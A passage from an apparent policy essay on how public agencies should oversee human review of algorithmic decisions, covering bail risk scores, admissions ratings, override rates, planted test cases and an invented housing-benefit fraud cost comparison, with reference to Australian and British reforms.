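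The model forecast students' results much better than people did, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.16. But in all four experiments that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts saw the model do better. Even so, people who had seen both were less likely to choose the model than people who had seen none of its forecasts. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on that person. Participants watched 10 or 15 forecasts, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether one bad mistake would have been enough to put them off the model.

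People do not usually start out distrusting algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice on average when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they believed it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have ended at 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's. None of them had seen the algorithm make a mistake. The two sets of experiments suggest that people may trust a new machine more than they should, then lose too much of that trust once they see its mistakes.

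Professional pride can also lead people to reject good advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the public, who had listened to it. The evidence about accuracy is weak because only three forecasts could be scored, but the results suggest that the professionals trusted themselves too much, rather than that they disliked machines in particular. In another of their experiments, 88 percent of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own.

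Vivid cases have a similar effect. Bail judges became harsher towards unrelated defendants after hearing a shocking case. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain this, since a violent crime draws attention to lenient judges. The cause matters because training might help a judge who overestimates the danger, but would do little for one who fears losing an election.

### Following advice about some people and not others

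Officials may also follow a machine selectively. In an experiment on predictions of teachers' performance, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern known as selective adherence. This pattern did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. The same research found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine, when other evidence contradicted the prediction.

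Something similar may have happened in Kentucky. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier paper by Albright found judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A court that tracked only how often its judges overrode the machine could miss this pattern. It would need to compare overrides for defendants of different races who had the same score and recommendation.

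### What happened in a Texas court and an admissions office

Travis County, Texas, abruptly introduced risk scores for bail, which let researchers compare cases just before and just after the change. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that the use of bonds requiring no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Judges may have lost confidence in the scores or drifted back to old habits. A county that evaluated the policy after six weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so an agency needs to keep measuring how its staff use a machine.

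Lee and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a selective American university, with 19,545 applications. They built two models that predicted the university's admissions decisions about equally well, and used both to rate each applicant from 1 to 10. The ratings differed for 73 percent of applicants. Admissions officers saw only one rating for each applicant, chosen at random, and had no indication that another model might rate the applicant differently.

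Applicants on whom the models disagreed were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher rating instead of the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers were clearly not copying the rating. But the study could not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would have raised these applicants' chances by a quarter, since only about 4 percent of them got in.

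The result also doesn't show whether the officers used the ratings well. They may have weighed them sensibly against essays and references, or ignored them. The university described the rating as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, so officers might respond differently to an explicit recommendation to admit or reject.

Officials' own accounts of how they use a machine are more reassuring. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line public officials and found that they most often combined the tool with their own judgment. Some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But officials who have stopped checking may not realise it or want to admit it. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures.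 If a judge cites a score to justify a decision already made, the court's records will show agreement with the machine even though the score had no influence.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight, though agencies may be tempted to use it because overrides are easy to count. Suppose two offices use the same machine and each overrides it in 5 percent of cases.

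| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that were right | 40 | 10 |
| Errors after review | 70 | 130 |

Suppose Office A's overrides correct 40 errors and add 10, while Office B's correct 10 and add 40. If a regulator told both offices to override more often, Office B would probably do more damage. If it told both to override less, Office A would correct fewer errors.

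An agency should also track how often overrides are right, since a low share suggests reflexive override. The share is 80 percent in Office A and 20 percent in Office B. It also needs to know what share of the machine's errors staff catch, since a low share suggests rubber-stamping. Staff catch 40 percent in Office A and 10 percent in Office B. The agency needs both figures because an office that made a single override, and was right, would score 100 percent on the first measure while catching only 1 percent of the machine's errors.

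Averages can also hide differences between officials. The American Constitution Society found wide variation in how closely judges followed risk tools. For example, an average override rate of 5 percent could come from a court where half the judges override 10 percent of the time and the other half never do.

### Planted test cases

An agency can measure how many errors its staff catch by mixing test files with known answers into their ordinary work. Suppose a benefits office gives a reviewer 500 test files over a year, and the machine's recommendation is wrong in 50 of them, for instance because it counted a loan as income. If the reviewer catches 10, the catch rate on the test is only 20 percent, even if the office's policy says that a human carefully reviews every decision. With 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is very probably between 11 and 33 percent.

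The other 450 files matter as well, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the reviewer in this example wrongly overturns 9 of the 450 correct recommendations, or 2 percent. If the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 real cases, the reviewer will correct about 20 of them and turn about 18 correct decisions into errors. The office would pay for 1,000 reviews to reduce errors from 100 to about 98.

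Dell'Acqua's experiment shows that researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy using cases whose right answers the researchers know, but it did not test whether planting such cases makes reviewers more alert. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect a machine's failures after repeated exposure to it, so an agency would have to repeat the test months after launch.

Test files take up staff time, and someone has to remove them before they lead to a payment or a penalty. The results will be misleading if reviewers can recognise the tests or if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The method suits factual errors better than wrong forecasts. A court can plant another person's criminal record in a file and see whether the judge notices, but it cannot plant a wrong prediction in the same way, because a defendant with a 10 percent risk of missing court will sometimes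 miss it.

### Deciding before seeing the output

An agency can ask for an official's own judgment before showing the machine's output, so that the output doesn't steer how the official reads the file. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI. These make people think before they accept the AI's advice, for example by having them decide first.

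This design takes longer, because the official has to work through each case as if there were no machine. It can also encourage reflexive override. Logg and colleagues report that people who make an estimate first usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice, although moving halfway to another person's estimate would generally be more accurate. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent and the tool puts it at 50 percent. Moving a third of the way would bring the judge to 30 percent, and moving halfway would bring the judge to 35 percent. If the tool predicts better than the judge, the judge should probably move more than halfway.

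When officials must record their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation, those in a hurry can enter a quick guess and wait for the machine's answer. An agency could limit both this temptation and the extra work by asking for a first judgment only in a random sample of cases. For those cases, it would have a record of the official's first judgment, the machine's recommendation and the official's final decision. Once the outcomes are known, the agency can count how often officials were right to change their minds and how often they should have kept their first answer.

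### Reasons for overrides and checks on approvals

Many agencies require officials to give a reason for an override, but the reason may contain no information. Albright notes that a judge in Kentucky could override the lenient recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk," to the court officer on the telephone. That phrase only repeats the judge's prediction. A useful reason would state a fact the machine lacked or had wrong, where the official found it, and why it matters. An example is "The defendant bought a one-way ticket abroad after the arrest," which a colleague could check.

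Officials can often supply facts that the algorithm lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. Recording officials' reasons for overruling the machine also lets an agency look for selective adherence. If officials treat an unstable address as a reason to overrule the machine mainly when the claimant belongs to a minority, the records will show that pattern across many cases, even if each reason looks acceptable on its own.

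However, tired officials have an incentive to agree with the machine if only overrides require a written reason, or if supervisors inspect only overrides. Those supervisors also miss most of the remaining errors. In Office A, 60 of the machine's errors were among the 950 decisions that staff approved, and only 10 errors were among the 50 overrides.

An agency should therefore send a random sample of approvals to a second official who does not know what the machine or the first official decided. In Office A, a sample of 100 approvals would contain about six errors. Staff who know someone may examine their approvals also have a reason to check properly before approving, and research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that social accountability reduces automation bias.

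Reviewing the sample takes staff time and will miss errors that both officials tend to make, such as the Michigan investigators' reliance on averaged wages. Some second reviews should therefore collect new evidence, such as weekly pay figures from the employer, instead of rereading the same file.

### Feedback on outcomes

Officials cannot learn which of their overrides work unless someone tells them what happened. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a planned randomised trial with about 50 bail judges in four Texas counties, including Travis. Every month or two, one group of judges would receive an email with individual feedback and tips. Researchers would compare release decisions and defendants' later misconduct between these judges and the others, which would test the feedback much better than asking judges whether they found it helpful.

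Feedback could also backfire. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the model's forecasts, their own forecasts and the right answers made participants less willing to use the model, even though it was more accurate than they were. They saw the results one case at a time, so each of the model's mistakes was visible. An agency might do better to report totals over several hundred cases, such as "you were right in 40 percent of the cases where you and the tool disagreed". Those experiments did not test totals, so the agency should try them with some staff before giving them to everyone.

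In bail cases, a report would also need to list missed court dates alongside the number of similar defendants who were released and returned to court. It still could not show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

### Sending officials only the uncertain cases

Officials who review every case have little time for the ones where they could help. An agency could let the machine decide clear cases and send the rest to officials. In simulations using New York's bail data, the safest policy divided the work roughly this way, with the algorithm deciding only when predicted risk was very low or very high.

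The admissions experiment suggests that comparing two models is one way to find uncertain cases. The two models disagreed most often about applicants in the middle of the range, and their ratings differed by three or more points for about one applicant in five. If a benefits agency built two sound models and sent officials only the cases with similarly large disagreements, an official who now gets 100 files a day might get 20, with 24 minutes for each.

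This approach fails when the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Robodebt's averaging produced an exact figure for every debt, with no sign of uncertainty, and two models trained on the same faulty records will often give the same wrong answer. The agency would still need people to check a random sample of the clear cases, and claimants would still need a way to present facts missing from the models' data.

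A person also can't necessarily decide an uncertain case better than a machine can. If 50 percent of defendants with a certain record miss court, a forecast of 50 percent may be the best anyone can do from that record. Sending the case to a judge will help only if the judge can learn more, for instance by asking the defendant how they plan to get to court. The extra 19 minutes are worth spending if officials use them to collect new facts.

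### Giving some officials more discretion

An agency that knows whose overrides usually prove right could give those people more freedom to depart from the machine. The better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city tended to stay better over time, which supports the idea, but an agency with few cases for each person can easily mistake luck for skill. Suppose 50 judges each make 50 overrides, and every judge has an even chance of being right each time. About five of them will still be right at least 60 percent of the time. A court should therefore check the results of its apparent best judges on a new set of cases before giving them more freedom.

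The agency would also have to review each official's discretion whenever it changed the machine, because an official who earned wide discretion under an old model may not deserve it under a better one. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, so they did better than inexperienced ones with the less accurate tool but worse with the more accurate one.

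Officials without a strong record could have less discretion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A court could let judges raise or lower a score by one point, which might make them less likely to ignore it altogether. A one-point change would make no difference for most defendants, but moving a defendant across Kentucky's 2011 cut-off, between 13 and 14 points, would have changed the recommendation. A court that allowed small adjustments would need to check whether they clustered around the cut-off.

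## Conditions for deferring, with a worked example

An agency has to justify each use of a machine separately, because it may have good grounds for letting the machine approve claims but not for letting it refuse them. Evidence from courts and welfare agencies suggests seven conditions for deferring to a machine, each of which someone outside the agency could check.

### What an agency would have to show

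| Condition | Evidence | If the agency falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The law lets a machine make this decision | A statute that says so, and a named person who answers for the results | Do not defer |
| The target is close to the decision's real aim | A comparison of the recorded outcome with the legal test | Weigh it, unless the target omits something the law requires |
| The machine does less harm through its errors than the officials it would replace | A local test at the planned cut-off, with results for each affected group | Do not defer without a test; weigh a small shortfall |
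| Acting on the prediction improves the outcome | A trial of what happens with and without the action | Weigh it, but do not defer if the action only does harm |
| Staff can find and undo mistakes before they do serious harm | Measured correction times and catch rates | Do not defer |
| The person affected can see the reasons and contest them | Disputes that have changed results | Do not defer on decisions against the person |
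| The agency keeps measuring and will stop if results worsen | A published limit on errors, and someone with the power to stop | Do not defer |

Some weaknesses are tolerable if the machine is strong elsewhere. A machine that is slightly less accurate than officials may still be worth using if it pays people in a day instead of two months. But accuracy cannot make up for a missing legal power or for mistakes that nobody can undo.

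In Australia, a system may make a decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The legislation must also name the position of the person ultimately responsible, usually a minister or agency head. This makes the responsible person someone who can change the system, which is usually beyond the power of a junior official who signs its decisions.

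The agency's use of a prediction determines how closely the model's target must match what the agency needs to know. Past overpayments are a reasonable guide to which claims to check, but they cannot show intent, so they could not support Michigan's findings of fraud.

Because of selective labels, the local test will leave some outcomes unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a strict rule, which keeps the official's decision unless following the machine would do less harm even in the worst case the data allow. The rule guards against wishful assumptions, but when evidence is limited, it also keeps officials in charge even though they may make more mistakes than the machine.

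Measures of fairness can conflict, so the agency should choose its measure, and the largest gap it will accept, before it sees the results. The test also needs to be large enough to estimate error rates for small groups. If a test includes 200 honest claimants from one group and the machine wrongly stops payments to four of them, the true error rate for honest claimants in that group could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent.

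An accuracy test does not measure whether the agency's action does any good. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which judges each bail decision by what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. If a defendant would have offended with or without cash bail, the method counts cash bail as correct, even though it prevented nothing. Stopping a fraudulent payment at least saves the money, so a benefits agency can meet this condition more easily than a court.

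In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent Australian member of parliament, describes a tool that failed the condition on undoing mistakes. She relied partly on press reports. A human assessor examines an older person and enters the results, and a program sets the person's level of aged-care support. Neither the assessor nor a reviewer could change the program's answer. A review could take up to 90 days, and the reviewer could only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same program. By September 2026 the government had allowed changes to results that were "clearly incorrect", according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). This change may not help someone whose needs the formula understates without any obvious mistake.

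People cannot contest a machine's decision if they don't know a machine made it. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 Australian agencies used automated decision-making and only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information regulator (OAIC), recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with simple examples.

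Publishing the full rules lets fraudsters shape their claims to fit them. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, suggests publishing the principles behind an algorithm instead of the algorithm itself. That might be enough for the public, but a person who has lost a benefit also needs to know which facts counted against them.

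The agency should set the limit that triggers withdrawal before launch, while it has no savings to protect. Suppose a machine stops 50 payments a quarter, and about 2.5 percent of its stops were wrong in testing. The agency investigates every stop and suspends the machine if four or more in a quarter prove wrong. If the error rate stayed at 2.5 percent, the agency would still suspend the machine by chance in about 4 percent of quarters. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, it would suspend the machine in about 75 percent of quarters.

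### How sure to be before acting

An agency can set its cut-off as a bail judge would, by comparing the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly acting, such as stopping an honest person's benefit, and C_FN the cost of wrongly not acting, such as paying a fraudulent claim. If *p* is the probability of fraud, stopping the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and making it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Stopping it is better when

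(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly stopping a payment is ten times as bad as wrongly making one, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent.

The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that the machine's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the machine gives each of 100 claims a 91 percent probability of fraud, but only 80 are fraudulent. If a missed fraud counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful stop as 10, stopping all 100 payments would cause 200 units of harm, and making all the payments would cause 80.

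The cut-off applies to each claim, not to the average of those the machine flags. With a cut-off of 91 percent, the machine might flag 100 claims, giving half of them a 99 percent probability of fraud and the other half 83 percent. The agency should not stop payment on the 83 percent group, even if 91 of the 100 claims prove fraudulent.

If the agency publishes the ratio it uses to weigh one kind of error against the other, claimants and legislators can object that it gives too little weight to an honest person's hardship. Even a high probability, such as 95 percent, is based on what happened in similar cases, so the agency must still obtain evidence about this claimant if the law requires it.

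### Deferring in one direction

For sensitive decisions, the Attorney-General's Department considers letting a system make "beneficial decisions only" and sending an official anything that might go against the person. Kentucky already uses this approach to release some defendants, and DWP uses it to approve most low-risk advances.

Suppose a missed fraud costs £2,000, wrongly stopping a payment costs £20,000, and an official can find out the truth for £100. If *p* is the probability of fraud, paying without a check is cheaper than checking when *p* × £2,000 is less than £100, which means *p* is below 5 percent. Stopping the payment without a check is cheaper only when (1 − *p*) × £20,000 is less than £100, which means *p* is above 99.5 percent. With these costs, the machine could approve many claims alone but refuse almost none. Real checks sometimes give the wrong answer, so they are worth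 less than this calculation suggests.

The department points out that if the law leaves no discretion, sending a refusal to an official may add cost and delay without changing the result. If a benefit starts at 18 and the applicant is 17, the official must refuse too. The recorded date of birth could be wrong, but letting applicants check and correct it before the refusal takes effect is a cheaper safeguard than review by an official.

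A decision in one person's favour can harm someone else. Releasing a defendant may endanger a victim, and giving one family priority for housing moves another down the list. At a child-protection hotline, closing reports automatically would spare families an investigation but could leave a child in danger. The machine should act alone only in the direction, for or against the person, where mistakes do less harm and the agency can find and undo them.

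### An invented benefit-fraud case

In this invented example, a city agency renews 10,000 housing benefit claims a year, of which 500 are fraudulent. A model estimates the probability that each claim is fraudulent. We assume the law permits all three arrangements below and claimants receive reasons they can contest.

The agency puts the loss from a missed fraud at £2,000 and counts each week an honest claimant goes without money as an equal loss. If the machine decides alone, nobody looks at the claim before the appeal, and a correction takes ten weeks. A wrongful stop then counts as a loss of £20,000, so the machine's cut-off is 91 percent. If an official has already examined the claim, a correction takes four weeks.

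In the mixed arrangement, the machine approves the 9,000 claims with the lowest scores, 150 of which are fraudulent. Officials obtain bank records for the other 1,000, at £100 each. Of these claims, 350 are fraudulent and 650 are honest. The officials miss 70 of the frauds and wrongly stop 10 of the honest claims.

| | Officials alone | Machine alone | Machine approves, officials check the rest |
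|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims wrongly stopped | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 250 | 300 | 220 |
| Weeks to correct a wrongful stop | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of wrongful stops | £240,000 | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| Cost of missed fraud | £500,000 | £600,000 | £440,000 |
| Staff and running costs | £200,000 | £20,000 | £120,000 |
| **Total** | **£940,000** | **£720,000** | **£640,000** |

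Paying every claim without checking it would cost £1,000,000, so any of the three arrangements is better than no check. The machine alone wrongly stops the fewest people, but they wait so long for a correction that the mixed arrangement does less harm to honest claimants overall. The agency should choose the mixed arrangement.

Now suppose officials are short of time and stop the payment on one flagged claim in ten without looking at the bank records. They would wrongly stop 74 honest claims instead of 10. They would miss 213 frauds instead of 220 and spend £10,000 less on checks. The total cost would rise to £1,128,000, which is more than the cost of paying everyone. The machine alone would now be the best choice.

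The mixed arrangement is so sensitive to skipped checks because the agency meant a flag to start a check, and only 35 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent, far below the 91 percent needed to stop a payment without checking. If reviewers accepted the flag without a check on about 16 of the 1,000 flagged claims, the machine alone would be cheaper.

The agency could protect the arrangement by changing what happens when an official skips the check. If the payment continues unless the official records new evidence against the claim, the same lapse in one case in ten lets more fraud through but doesn't harm honest claimants. The total would be £678,000, and the mixed arrangement would again be the cheapest.

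A weaker model would also change the choice. In the example, a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random. DWP reports a figure of 2.9 for its own model. With that figure, the mixed arrangement would cost about £990,000, and using officials alone would be the best choice.

Faster correction can partly make up for less certainty. If the agency could restore a wrongly stopped payment in one week instead of ten, a wrongful stop by the machine would cost £2,000, and the machine's cut-off would fall to 50 percent. But the table assumes that everyone who wrongly loses the benefit gets it back. In Michigan most people did not appeal, and a claimant who never appeals may go without money for much longer than ten weeks.

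The agency would have to estimate these figures. If it investigated a random 1,000 of the 9,000 approved claims, it would find about 17 frauds, and the total among all 9,000 could be anywhere from about 90 to 240. This uncertainty would not affect the choice between the machine alone and the mixed arrangement, because both pay all of those claims. The choice depends more on how carefully officials check the flagged claims, which the agency can measure by planting test cases.

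### What each side would change

People who favour the better predictor would accept the local test and the monitoring, since Coglianese and Lai already ask agencies to compare machines with current practice. They would object to imposing the conditions only on machines. If untested officials make more harmful mistakes than the machine, strict conditions on the machine can keep the worse decision-maker in place. They would therefore also require evidence that human reviewers improve decisions, and would reject an official's sign-off that made decisions less accurate. In the example, they would remove officials who kept rubber-stamping and let the machine decide.

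Those who want a human decision-maker would respond to the same problem by giving the officials more time. They would also require a person to make the first decision if the law calls for judgment. Australia's procedures give them some support. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns drafters that Senate committees will ask whether a system would apply fixed criteria to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case. Such decisions include whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. A decision about benefit fraud can also require judgment, for instance about whether a claimant misunderstood the form.

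Many people may want more human involvement than the list requires. Nearly 85 percent of the 761 people who responded to a survey of Chaney's constituents wanted human oversight of all automated decisions, and the rest wanted it for complex ones. But people who answer a politician's survey may not represent the public, and opinion was much more evenly divided in the experiments where people chose between a human and an algorithm.

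Critics of prediction would be strictest about the target and about whether the agency's action helps, and would probably let a failure on either one rule out a system. They would also make the agency consider alternatives to prediction, such as a simpler form that prevents honest mistakes. Green would add public approval before launch. Some would reject the cut-off for pretrial detention because, if missed crimes were given enough weight, it could justify jailing people who would probably have done nothing wrong. The critics' objections to forecasting are weaker in the invented case, where the model estimates whether a claim is false now and bank records can often show whether it is.

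### Official frameworks

Australia has been trying to write such rules since Robodebt. The trade magazine IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission complained that Parliament had authorised automation piecemeal, without standards for which decisions agencies should automate. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework in which people have a clear path to review, agencies explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts can examine the rules. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

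The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes the framework's public consultation, which ended in January 2025. According to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026), ministers still listed developing the framework among their plans in July 2026.

In the meantime, agencies have the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide to good practice. According to Australian Government Architecture, a government website on digital projects, the guide covers whether automation is suitable, administrative law, privacy, governance, continued accuracy, and transparency and accountability. These subjects overlap with the conditions on legal authority, reasons and monitoring. But the guide is voluntary, and Chaney writes that it is unclear whether any agency complies with it. A December 2025 policy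 requires an impact assessment and a named accountable official, among other things, but it applies only to AI. It would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, which was a fixed rule.

Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would cover fixed rules as well. According to a machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), on the parliamentary tracker OPAX, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. It would also require a risk assessment before launch and a meaningful explanation for the people affected. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit systems, and officials would have to be able to override high-risk ones.

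British regulations that took effect in May 2026 require the data protection regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

Chaney's proposals are close to the seven conditions on legal authority, reasons and correction, but weaker on accuracy. In her policy paper, she proposes that agencies publish their test results and keep testing after launch. She does not ask them to measure how often their officials make mistakes on the same cases, or to set an error rate at which they must withdraw a system. She also treats the power to override as a protection in itself, although most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had that power and made worse decisions than the algorithm.
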